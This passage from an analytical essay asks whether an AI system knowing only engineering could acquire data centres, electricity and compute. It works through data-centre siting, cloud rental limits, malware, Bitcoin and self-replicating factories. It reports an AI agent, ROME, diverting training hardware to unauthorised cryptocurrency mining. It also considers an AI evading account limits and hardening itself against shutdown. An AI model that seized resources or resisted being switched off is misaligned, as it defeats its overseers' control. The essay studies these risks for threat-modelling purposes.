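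Lenders also want to know whether a customer will pay. Microsoft is rich enough that they rarely doubt it, but other AI sites depend on a chain of firms that each have to trust the next. In Abilene, Texas, the original plan was for Crusoe to build a data centre and lease it to Oracle, which would lease it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use, according to Data Center Dynamics. Crusoe didn't have to find the land. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) explains that this was done by Lancium, a firm whose only business is finding land and providing power infrastructure, and that Lancium had just secured $600 million for the site's first 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI could use the computers without knowing any landowners in Abilene, as long as the other firms and their investors believed that somebody would pay the rent.

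### Land that somebody else had cleared

Mount Pleasant originally prepared its land for Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that planned to spend $10 billion on a flat-screen factory. In 2017 the village created a special tax district of 3,921 acres for the company. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Tax Incremental District No. 5* describes how the village and its partners, including the county, financed infrastructure and bought land. Many homes stood on this land. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft moving forward with Mount Pleasant data center plans at Foxconn site* shows a former subdivision of thirteen properties with one house left in July 2019.

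The village and county spent $330 million preparing the land for Foxconn, according to the Wisconsin Technology Council, but the company built much less than it had promised. So Microsoft found a large, empty site with roads and utilities, in a village that badly needed taxpayers. Paul Engelis, Microsoft's director of community engagement, called it "kind of the perfect parcel of land".

A planner that knew only engineering could have reached the same conclusion from a map, but it might not have understood why nobody was using the land. Foxconn had paid $60 million in 2017 for rights over the land, so Microsoft and the village could not complete the sale without Foxconn's agreement. In a separate agreement, Foxconn gave up its rights to the 315 acres and received Microsoft's payment, minus costs.

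Foxconn's history also helps explain the other terms. Microsoft had to start building by July 2026 and begin a second phase by July 2033, or the village and county could buy the land back at the original price. In return, Microsoft could recover 42 per cent of the extra property tax on its buildings, up to $5 million a year. When it bought more land later in 2023, it guaranteed that its new investments would have an assessed value of at least $1.4 billion by 2028, according to RCEDC (2023), the county's economic development corporation. Officials had waited years for the factory Foxconn promised, so they had good reason to care about deadlines and guaranteed taxes. A buyer that didn't know this might have offered a higher price without addressing those concerns.

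### Joining the grid

The first phase of Microsoft's data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, needs up to 400 megawatts, about 7.5 per cent of the maximum capacity of the local utility, We Energies, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*. The transmission company ATC is building about $625 million of high-voltage lines and substations to meet the area's growing demand. The state's Public Service Commission had to approve them, according to ATC's *Western Feed Transmission Line Project*.

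The commission also had to decide what very large customers would pay. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026) announced the decision on 24 April 2026, eight days after the first building began operating, according to Epoch AI. Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK'd* reported that the commissioners extended the minimum contract to 15 years and lowered the threshold for the new terms from 500 megawatts to 100. They also refused to make other customers pay part of the cost of certain new power plants. Microsoft had therefore spent billions on a building before it knew the final terms for running it. That was sensible only if it had some idea of what the commissioners were likely to accept.

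In other places, connecting to the grid takes much longer. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to bring a data centre or another large facility online. Data centres also increasingly need new power plants, which face long waits of their own. In 2025, the median time from a plant's connection request to a signed agreement was well over three years, and plants took more than five years to begin operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by the American Public Power Association.

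These queues are hard to interpret without knowing why people join them. *Speed to Power*, a presentation from the same laboratory (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), reports that by May 2026 large customers had asked a single Texas utility, Oncor, for more than 180 gigawatts, roughly the output of 180 large nuclear reactors. But some requests are speculative, and a developer may file similar ones with several utilities and build only where the first connection comes through. Kahrl and Frick's longer report discusses requiring developers to disclose such duplicates. Among power plants, only 13 per cent of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025. A system with signal-level knowledge could learn a withdrawal rate like this and discount the queue accordingly, but it would do badly if a new fee suddenly led most of the speculators to withdraw.

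Grid connection rules are also changing. In June 2026 federal regulators ordered six grid operators to show that their rules would let large customers connect quickly without shifting costs to everyone else. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November PJM, one of the six, proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review. Developers had hoped for a faster federal process, but *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) describes the rules as more fractured than ever.

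### Water and chips

Water was a smaller engineering problem than electricity. Microsoft expects the Mount Pleasant site to use 8.4 million gallons a year. We Energies says that power generation can draw up to 1.15 million gallons a minute from Lake Michigan before returning it, so the data centre's annual use equals about seven minutes of that flow. But a buyer near the lake doesn't automatically have a right to its water, because the Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among eight states, restricts piping water out of the area that drains into the lakes. Mount Pleasant is only partly inside that area. Backup diesel generators also usually need an air-pollution permit.

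Epoch AI estimates that the building uses Nvidia's B200 chips. A buyer who wants hundreds of thousands of them has to negotiate over delivery dates, and when chips are scarce, the seller decides who waits. (Making chips without any human suppliers is a separate engineering question.)

Export controls also limit who can buy. The United States introduced licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Microsoft needed no export licence to install chips in Wisconsin, but two foreign buyers offering the same price for the same chip could get different answers because of where their parent companies are headquartered. Sellers must also consider whether a buyer is hiding the chips' real destination. Some of these refusals would look arbitrary to a system that knew only physics and prices.

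Each step at Mount Pleasant drew on knowledge of rules, and several also drew on knowledge of particular people. Microsoft supplied only part of it. The classification here is approximate:

| Step | Social knowledge used | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and accounts | Rule: who can sign, own and borrow | Microsoft and its bank |
| Clearing the land | Rule: public finance; mind: what homeowners would accept | The village and county, before Microsoft arrived |
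| Buying the land | Rule: Foxconn's rights; mind: what local officials feared | Microsoft, the village and the county |
| Electricity | Rule: tariffs and approvals; mind: what regulators would accept | Microsoft, We Energies and ATC |
| Water | Rule: permits and limits on lake water | Microsoft and local officials |
| Chips | Signal: prices and delivery times; rule: export law | Microsoft and its suppliers |

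### Farmland beside a power station

In 2025 Microsoft tried to build another data centre in the same county, in the village of Caledonia. The site looked excellent on engineering grounds. Tom's Hardware reported that it was a little over a mile from a large power station and had room for three buildings and a 15-acre substation. We Energies owned the land, so Microsoft had only one seller to deal with. But the village would have to rezone 244 acres of farmland before Microsoft could build.

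Residents of Caledonia, Wisconsin, at first knew the plan for a data centre only as "Project Nova". Wisconsin Public Radio's *Caledonia Residents Speak Out Against Planned Data Center* (2025) reported on 11 September that the company behind it was still unknown. Microsoft had identified itself by a neighbourhood meeting two weeks later, where its staff answered questions about water, energy and noise. On 29 September hundreds of people filled the village hall. More than forty residents spoke against the rezoning, but the plan commission recommended it by five votes to two, according to Particle.news' *Caledonia Plan Commission Approves Rezoning for Proposed Microsoft AI Data Center*. The residents objected to the demand for water and energy, traffic, noise, light at night and the loss of farmland. TMJ4 News reported that more than 2,000 people signed a petition. On 10 October, before the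 village board voted, Microsoft's *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025) announced that the company would not proceed with the site.

An engineering-only planner could have predicted most of the physical effects that residents complained about, including how loud the fans would be at the nearest house and how many lorries would pass it. It probably would not have known which of these effects would bring hundreds of people to a meeting. For example, Microsoft told residents that its newer cooling systems circulate the same liquid and need no more water after the first fill. A planner might have thought this settled the complaint about water, but residents who didn't trust a company that had only just given its name had less reason to accept the assurance.

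Some of the opposition was about location rather than technology. One resident, Valerie Lancelle, told TMJ4 News that "we're not against the development, we're against it in that space". An AI planner with records of hundreds of earlier proposals might have learned that rezoning farmland near houses often fails, and chosen an industrial site without knowing why anyone likes farmland.

Microsoft did not foresee the outcome either, although it employed people to understand communities and had pledged money for local training and ecological restoration. Its knowledge of people may have been more useful afterwards, when it had to decide whether winning the vote would be worth the resentment. By withdrawing early, it kept the goodwill of officials whose help it still wanted elsewhere in the county. A planner that considered only engineering would have seen a favourable recommendation and no physical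 obstacle, and might have kept going.

### How often opponents succeed

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the largest published estimate of successful opposition. It counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, and sells its detailed reports, so it benefits commercially if people think the subject is important. Its free summary doesn't explain how it decides that opposition caused a delay. It also combines blocked and delayed projects, although a developer may easily recover from a three-month delay.

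Relae, which also tracks these projects, counted only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their combined value at $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, as Microsoft did in Caledonia. Developers can withdraw for several reasons, so these five are the hardest to attribute to opposition.

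Community opposition is only one reason for delay. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects due that year would open late or not at all. It cited power constraints and equipment shortages as well as community opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the industry, disputed the widely repeated claim that half of the year's capacity would be delayed or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) recommends checking each project's filings instead.

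In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town sided with the developers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organised, so these towns are not a random sample. But the results show that opponents who get that far nearly always win.

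Past records can mislead a planner because residents learn how to oppose data centres. Data Center Watch says that opponents now share tactics, and that the number of active groups more than doubled in one quarter. A planner that relied on what it had learned in 2024 about which sites were easy to rezone would have chosen badly in 2026.

### When the buyer moves the price

Some of this opposition began with electricity prices. Wholesale prices have risen by as much as 267 per cent in areas around data centres, according to Majkut and colleagues, though other causes may have contributed. Households eventually pay for some of the increase and some of the new power lines. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results partly to anger about utility costs and pollution. A small customer can ignore its own effect on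 the price of electricity, but companies building data centres change the price for other people, who can vote against the next project.

In 2026, AI orders took up about half of the capacity for making memory chips, and the resulting shortage raised the prices of phones and computers.

In Hayek's account, a phone manufacturer doesn't need to know why memory has become expensive. It only has to use less or pay more. AI companies are in a different position because their combined orders have driven up the price. A large AI company has to consider how its own order will affect the price and what its rivals will do. A new memory factory also takes years to build, and a manufacturer that expects AI spending to collapse won't build one just because today's price is high. A buyer can persuade it to build by committing to purchases years in advance, but to offer the right commitment, the buyer needs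 some idea of which risks worry the manufacturer.

A system with only signal-level knowledge would see the price rise whenever it bought, and might learn to buy more slowly. But it would have no record of how others react to a buyer of its size.

### Renting by the hour

A customer who rents a processor by the hour avoids nearly all of this. The provider has already bought the land, negotiated with the utility and met the residents, and it includes those costs in the hourly price. The customer needs an account, a way to pay and a few commands that work the same way every time. Once the account exists, signal-level knowledge may be enough for everything else.

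Published prices and limits give a rough idea of how many processors a customer can rent before a person reviews the account. In 2025 an H100, an advanced AI processor, commonly rented for about $3 an hour. RunPod, a rental company, let ordinary accounts spend up to $80 an hour before they had to contact its staff. That is enough for 26 H100s, at a cost of about $56,000 a month. Amazon Web Services was stricter, with a default limit of zero for its most powerful AI machines. New customers had to request an increase, and software could approve small requests while staff considered large ones. A person may therefore look at an account before it has rented any advanced processors, and will probably do so before it has rented more than a few dozen.

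To rent nine hundred H100s, the pi system would need about 35 accounts at RunPod's limit, and fraud departments look for customers who open many accounts to avoid a limit. To match the first building at Mount Pleasant, it would need about 17,000 accounts and $11.7 billion a year, nearly as much as the building cost. No provider keeps that many processors idle, so the price would rise long before the system got them all.

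A provider may also let a customer who has paid every bill for a year rent much more than a new customer could. A system could build up that record without understanding why it mattered, though an employee who could explain the project to the provider might get the same increase in an afternoon. Eventually the orders would exceed what the provider had available, and the provider would have to find another site. The provider's staff would then go to the village meetings, so the system renting the processors would not need to know about the village.

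## Organisms and software that gain resources without knowing anything about people

Even renting processors by the hour requires opening an account and paying. Weeds, rats and some computer programs have gained land, electricity and computing time without doing either. None of them understands property or prices, and few can predict anything a person will do, so they are the closest examples we have of gaining resources without knowing about people. But their success also depends on information that evolution or a human author put into their design, and some of it is about people.

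### Species that take land

The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's forest birds. It needed no knowledge of shipping to get there. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 species that have established themselves in new regions after people carried them there. They class more than 3,500 of these as invasive because studies have found that they do harm.

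Roy and colleagues estimate that biological invasions cost more than $423 billion in 2019, and they think the true figure is probably much higher. Damage makes up 92 per cent of the estimate, and spending on managing the invaders makes up the other 8 per cent, about $34 billion. These figures measure what people lost, which may be very different from what the species gained. Zebra mussels that block a power station's water intake, for example, gain only a few square metres of pipe.

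Invasive species don't need people's consent to take land, but people usually transport them there. A rat that swims ashore from a merchant ship, for example, doesn't have to understand trade, but it depends on trade for the ship. People introduced many species on purpose, for their supposed benefits, and carried others by accident in cargo. Nearly 70 per cent of invasive marine species spread by growing on ships and other equipment.

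Most of the information in an invader's genes concerns things like food and frost, but some of it concerns people. For centuries, rice farmers in Asia weeded by hand and pulled up whatever did not look like rice. One form of barnyard grass, a common weed, now looks so much like young rice that weeders often miss it. The grass has no representation of a weeder, but generations of weeding have left information in its genes about what weeders look for. This resembles an implicit human model, except that the plant can't use the information for anything else. The information also accumulated very wastefully, since farmers destroyed most of the plants that looked wrong. And looking like rice doesn't protect the grass when a farmer sows in straight rows and pulls up everything growing between them.

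When people organise against an invader, they often succeed. Roy and colleagues report 1,550 eradications or attempted eradications on 998 islands over the past century, 88 per cent of which succeeded. Eradication is easiest on islands, because few new animals arrive to replace those killed. Plants are harder to eradicate than animals, since their seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years. Nobody seems to have completely eradicated an established invader in the sea.

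People have also eradicated animals from larger areas. The coypu, a big South American rodent, escaped from British fur farms and spread through the wetlands of East Anglia. Years of trapping failed to get rid of it, perhaps partly because the trappers would lose their jobs when they caught the last one. In 1981 a new campaign promised them a large bonus if they finished within ten years, and by the end of the decade the coypu were gone. The trappers' original terms may have protected the coypu, but the animals could not notice this or prevent the change.

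Many invasive species have never faced a campaign like this. According to Roy and colleagues, 45 per cent of countries do not invest in managing invasive species, and 83 per cent have no national law specifically about them. People may also disagree about whether to act, since a tree that dries up a farmer's stream may provide firewood for another family. Invasive species therefore occupy some land that nobody has seriously tried to reclaim.

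### Programs that take computers

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the Internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, says that the program reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them, almost a tenth, within hours.

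The Morris worm did little with the computers it infected except copy itself, which slowed many of them so badly that people soon noticed. University experts had removed it from most sites after two days, though Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, says that it disrupted normal work and connections for many days. If acquiring a resource means gaining lasting use of it, the worm acquired almost nothing.

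The worm had no model of people, but its author knew how people ran computers. GAO blamed its spread on software flaws and on lax security at some sites. A program can exploit people's carelessness without any information about them if its author has planned for that carelessness. Agencies and other groups afterwards set up emergency response centres, so later worms faced people whose job was to stop them.

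Later programs mined cryptocurrency for criminals on hijacked computers. Mining means running certain calculations, for which many cryptocurrencies pay coins. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined about 1.2 million malicious mining programs collected between 2007 and 2019. They estimate that criminals had mined at least 4.37 per cent of all the coins in circulation of one cryptocurrency, Monero, worth about $58 million. Of 2,235 campaigns that mined Monero, 2,013 earned less than 100 coins each, or roughly $10,000, and only 15 earned more than 10,000 coins.

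Monero's developers sometimes change the calculation that miners have to perform, to discourage the use of specialised chips. An honest miner deals with this by installing a new version of the software. A criminal has to get the new version onto every hijacked computer. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil followed three such changes and found fewer campaigns still active after each one:

| Change to Monero | Campaigns still active afterwards |
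|---|---|
| April 2018 | 27.6% |
| October 2018 | 10.7% |
| March 2019 | 3.5% |

The changes probably did not cause all of this decline. Some campaigns may have ended earlier for other reasons, and the researchers' data stop only weeks after the last change, when some criminals may still have been updating their software. But many hijacked computers kept running the old calculation after it stopped earning anything. The outdated programs still had processors and electricity, and could not detect that the work had become worthless.

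Campaigns that earned at least 100 coins were about twice as likely as smaller ones to survive the first change, though surviving longer also gave them more time to earn. The human operator of the most profitable campaign kept adapting. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the campaign's accounts to the largest mining pools, which combine many miners' work and share out the rewards. One pool banned two of the accounts, and the operator moved to another pool, although the campaign's income then fell considerably. The mining program did not have to understand the ban, because the operator understood it and responded.

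Some criminals also depended on Coinhive, a business they didn't control. It let website owners earn money by mining cryptocurrency on their visitors' computers, and criminals began to use it too. According to *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025), this kind of hijacking fell sharply when Coinhive closed in 2019, until criminals found other services.

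### Wheat and the farmers who plant it

Wheat grows on about 220 million hectares, roughly a seventh of the world's cropland. Farmers clear this land for it, kill competing plants, add fertiliser and sow the seed because they can eat the wheat or sell it.

Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen. Domesticated wheat holds on to them, which makes harvesting much easier but would make it hard for the plant to spread by itself. Early farmers probably caused this change without planning it, by collecting more grain from the plants that had not yet dropped theirs and sowing some of it the next year. In the twentieth century, breeders deliberately produced wheat with short stems, which could support heavier heads of grain without falling over.

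Farmers and breeders have put much information about human needs into wheat's genes, but the plant doesn't have to use it to deal with people. The pi system would be in a similar position if its digits sold well.

But the farmers can change their minds. Americans planted about 88 million acres of wheat in 1981 and only about half as much in recent years, partly because maize and soybeans became more profitable. Thousands of farmers responded to prices without any organised campaign against wheat, and the wheat could do nothing to change their decisions.

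### How Bitcoin gets its electricity

Bitcoin's software has no representation of a miner, a power company or a government, yet people supply its network with more electricity than many countries use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains how this works. Miners' computers collect recent transactions into a block. To add the block to a shared record, a computer must find a number that, when combined with the block's data, produces an output beginning with enough zeros. The only practical way to find one is to try huge quantities of numbers. The first miner to succeed publishes the block, other users check the answer almost instantly, and the miner receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus any transaction fees.

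Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that somebody solves it about every ten minutes, however many computers are trying. The solutions produce about 450 new bitcoins a day, which were worth roughly $32 million at the 5 March 2026 price of about $71,000 each.

An example with round numbers shows why machine owners use so much electricity to earn this reward. Suppose all the machines are identical, each uses $6 of electricity a day, and the owners ignore the purchase price.

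| Situation | Daily reward, whole network | Machines | Daily reward per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining is profitable | $30 million | 3 million | $10 |
| More people join | $30 million | 5 million | $6 |
| The price of bitcoin doubles | $60 million | 5 million | $12 |
| More people join again | $60 million | 10 million | $6 |

When a machine earns $10 a day, its owner makes $4 after paying for electricity, so others buy machines too. They stop when a machine earns only what its electricity costs. If the price of bitcoin then doubles, mining becomes profitable again and the number of machines can double. By the end, people are running more than three times as many machines as at the start, but the network still produces about 450 bitcoins a day.

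Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) put Bitcoin's electricity use at 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5 per cent of the world's total. Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance said that by December 2025 the network was using electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year, up 38 per cent in eighteen months, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is probably between 0.6 and 0.7 per cent of world consumption. It averages about 22 gigawatts, nearly ten times what Epoch AI expects Microsoft's whole Mount Pleasant site to draw in 2028. The 190 terawatt-hour estimate is preliminary and relies largely on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the network's computing power.

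The reward appears large enough to pay for this electricity. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, a price Cambridge researchers have used in their estimates, 190 terawatt-hours would cost $9.5 billion a year. At bitcoin's March 2026 price, a year's new coins would be worth about $11.7 billion. The two figures come from different dates and leave out transaction fees, but they suggest that miners spend most of what they earn on electricity, as the example predicts.

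Bitcoin's software has a form of signal-level knowledge because it measures how quickly blocks have been arriving and adjusts the difficulty of mining. The arrival times reflect decisions by people on several continents, but the software uses only the times. Its pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, relied on the simple assumption that enough people will run machines if it pays. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, which explains how its researchers estimate Bitcoin's electricity use, similarly treats miners as "rational economic agents" who use only profitable hardware.

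That assumption isn't enough to explain Bitcoin's success. Thousands of other cryptocurrencies also offer rewards, some using almost the same code, but most use hardly any electricity because few people want the coins. Bitcoin's rewards can pay for 22 gigawatts because millions of people believe others will keep wanting bitcoins, a belief the code could not have guaranteed.

Governments have tried to limit mining. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and many miners left the country. But some reportedly carried on illegally, and China still had 21 per cent of major Bitcoin mining that December, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge data. Iran and Kazakhstan restricted mining over worries about their power supplies, and in 2022 New York State stopped issuing certain permits for two years. The network's electricity consumption has still grown, because machines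 that are no longer allowed in one place can be run at a profit by people in another.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, lost nearly all of its electricity without any government having to find the miners' machines. On 15 September 2022 the people who ran the network changed its rules so that it stopped rewarding calculation and began choosing who would add each block according to how much currency they had put at risk. The miners switched off their machines or used them for something else. According to the Congressional Research Service, some outside analyses have supported Ethereum's prediction that the change would reduce its energy use by 99.5 per cent.

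Bitcoin could also lose its miners, because a company with a good grid connection can use the power for something else, just as an American farmer can plant a crop other than wheat. The Energy Mag reports that in the survey behind the latest estimate, about 10 per cent of mining companies said they already used some of their power for AI or similar computing, and more than 40 per cent of the others were definitely exploring it.

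### An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency

In 2025 a team using Alibaba's cloud service was training ROME, an AI agent that writes software and carries out other tasks on computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own account, says that a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept recurring at times when ROME was using tools and running code. Among other unauthorised actions, the agent had diverted some of its training hardware to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

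The team does not report how much computing power the agent diverted, whether it earned any coins or who would have received them. It is also unclear why the agent took these actions. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. That description fits both an agent that sought more resources for some purpose and one that repeated something it had seen in other people's code.

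ROME's training included information about people. It drew on about a million public software projects, many with discussions among their programmers, and included practice with simulated shops and users. But the mining required no dealings with anyone. The agent already had access to the processors, and a cryptocurrency network accepts correct calculations from any source, without a fraud reviewer.

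A system that knew only about software might be able to do the same thing if it had come across mining. The pi system probably wouldn't mine, because it knows only physics and mathematics. To it, a number that produces a long string of zeros is no more valuable than any other, and finding one uses time that could go to calculating pi. It would have a reason to mine only if it learned that coins could get it something useful, such as a server, and it would then have to find a seller who accepted them.

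Besides investigating the traffic, the team created examples of agents completing similar tasks safely, to use in further training. Trappers can remove a coypu from a marsh but can't retrain it to stay out, whereas an AI's developers may be able to change both what it can reach and what it tries to do, as long as they still control it.

### When people try to stop it

Successful weeds and computer worms make ignorance look less of a handicap than it is, because we hear much less about the failures. Nobody knows how many introduced species died out soon after they arrived, and most of the criminal cryptocurrency-mining campaigns earned little. Evolution can produce something that works through enormous numbers of variations, nearly all of which die out. A single AI system that loses its servers on the first attempt might not get a second, unless it had many copies or its developers kept trying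 new versions.

Engineering skill would help greatly against some kinds of response. When Monero changed its calculation, a mining program that could read the new specification could have updated itself without knowing who had made the change or why. If one pool closed its account, the program could have tried another, which takes only signal-level knowledge. An engineer could also build things that are hard to remove, as evolution has done with seeds that survive for years in the soil. A capable engineer would therefore probably be harder for people to defeat than worms and rodents have been.

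However, deliberate attempts to stop a system differ from the faults that engineers usually plan for. Suppose the pi system has two power supplies, and each fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, as with storms and worn-out parts, both will fail on the same day only about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. But officials who want the system shut down can disconnect both supplies on the same morning. A system that treated the disconnection as a coincidence might order a third supply from the same utility, which officials could also disconnect.

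The pi system could avoid this mistake without studying human psychology. A chess program plans for its opponent's best reply without knowing what the opponent is like. Similarly, the pi system could assume that something in the world will always do whatever harms the system most. This would be much harder than in chess, where the rules define every possible move. Bitter vine, a weed from Central and South America, spread through farms and forests in Asia and the Pacific. Starting in 2006, people released a fungus from the vine's native region that attacks it, and the fungus has controlled it effectively in five countries. A planner observing the vine's new surroundings could have anticipated this only by considering organisms that weren't there and people who might bring them in.

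Preparing for every possible attack would also be very expensive. A system that understood its opponents could prepare for the attacks they were likely to make, or give them a reason not to attack. For example, it might find that the neighbours would drop their objections if it replaced the loudest fans, whereas a system that knew only engineering might spend a thousand times as much on a stronger fence.

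People would probably respond faster to an AI that was taking over data centres than they do to invasive species. ROME's developers held an urgent meeting on the morning of the first serious alerts, while many governments still spend nothing on invasive species that have been spreading for decades. The long success of some weeds is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI could keep computers it had taken, though a better one if each loss was too small for anyone to investigate.

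People who profit from a system can defend it using knowledge of society that the system lacks. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration obtained emergency permission to collect data on cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. After the matter went to court, the agency withdrew the survey on 1 March as part of its negotiations with Bitcoin mining companies. Bitcoin's software contains nothing about courts or government surveys, but the companies had a business to protect and lawyers to represent them.

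## Engineering studies of production that needs no human economy

People supply electricity to Bitcoin's network because they hope to profit from it, and they give land to wheat for much the same reason. A system that made everything it needed from rock and sunlight would not depend on people wanting it or selling to it, so in principle it could grow very large without knowing anything about them. Nobody has built such a system, but since the 1940s engineers and mathematicians have been working out what one would involve.

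### A machine in a sea of spare parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to think seriously about how a machine could reproduce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined. It is surrounded by spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. It joins the parts together until it has built a second machine, then copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

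Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways. It follows the tape as instructions while it builds, and afterwards it copies the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The copying answers an old objection that a machine would need a complete description of itself to reproduce, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

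This machine understands nothing about what it is making or about people, but it is given parts that somebody had to make. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that supplying ready-made parts can make reproduction trivial. A robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot will reproduce very easily, because a factory has already done nearly all the work.

### A factory grown on the Moon

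In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group tried to design a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon, where only soil and sunlight would be readily available. It would start as a 100-tonne seed, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. After landing, robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs and pave a disc 120 metres across. Other robots would dig soil for chemical plants to separate into useful materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn the materials into parts, and assembly robots would turn the parts into more machines, all under a roof of solar cells.

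The group assumed that a working seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. Its estimates for the individual machines added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with that target. The group called these figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

If each factory works only on its own copy, the number of factories doubles every working year. After ten doublings there are 1,024, making 102,400 tonnes a year. Growth is faster if all the factories work together on each new one, because it is finished sooner and can help build the next. The number then multiplies by about 2.7 a year, just as interest grows faster when compounded continuously than when compounded annually. On this basis Freitas and Zachary (1981), who published a shorter account of the design, expected output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years. However, the study group's table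 allows two calendar years for every working year, so it reaches that level after twenty.

The study group divided closure, or self-sufficiency in parts and inputs, into closure of matter, energy and information. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but relied on instructions from engineers in Houston would lack information closure. Ellery adds in *Are self-replicating machines feasible?* that a factory must make both its components and all the tools for making them.

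The tools are the main difficulty, because each one contains parts that need further tools. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m new kinds. The full list then has 1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) kinds, which equals 1,000/(1 − m) when m is below 1. That is 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5 and 20,000 if m is 0.95. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The list ends somewhere, because the world's industries together make all the machines they use. But they do so with billions of people and an enormous number of suppliers. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. It might fit on a 120-metre disc or be nearly as large as the existing economy.

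### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of space factories that did not have to copy themselves had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. Engineers called the remaining items, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a factory would need only small quantities of them.

Imports don't stay small if the factory keeps doubling. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year weighs 102,400 tonnes after ten years, a gain of 102,300 tonnes. At 95 per cent closure by mass, 5 per cent of that gain, or 5,115 tonnes, has to be imported. More generally, a seed of mass M with closure c needs total imports of (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1) after n doublings.

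| Closure | Imports in year 1 (tonnes) | Imports in year 10 (tonnes) | Total over ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 |
| 95% | 5 | 2,560 | 5,115 |
| 99% | 1 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 51.2 | 102.3 |

Even at 99.9 per cent closure, the factory imports slightly more than the weight of the original seed. To keep its imports at 5 tonnes a year, it would have to halve the imported share every year, reaching about 99.99 per cent closure by the tenth year.

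On Earth, this would also change what the factory had to know. In its first year it could order 5 tonnes of bearings and circuit boards at the listed price, like any other small customer, and signal-level knowledge might be enough. By the tenth year it would be ordering 2,560 tonnes, and its suppliers would have reason to ask what it was for. Any one of them could stop the growth by refusing to sell a part the factory could neither make nor replace. A system that is 95 per cent self-sufficient therefore still has to deal with people, and with more of them as it grows.

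A factory must do a lot of extra processing to produce the last few per cent of its inputs itself, even when those inputs are simple elements. Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil it must process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of product. Their formula is R = O/(E × I), where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which they assume is 0.93. Suppose a machine is half iron and 1 per cent copper. Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron, so each kilogram of machine needs about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron. The same soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the copper needs about 750 kilograms.

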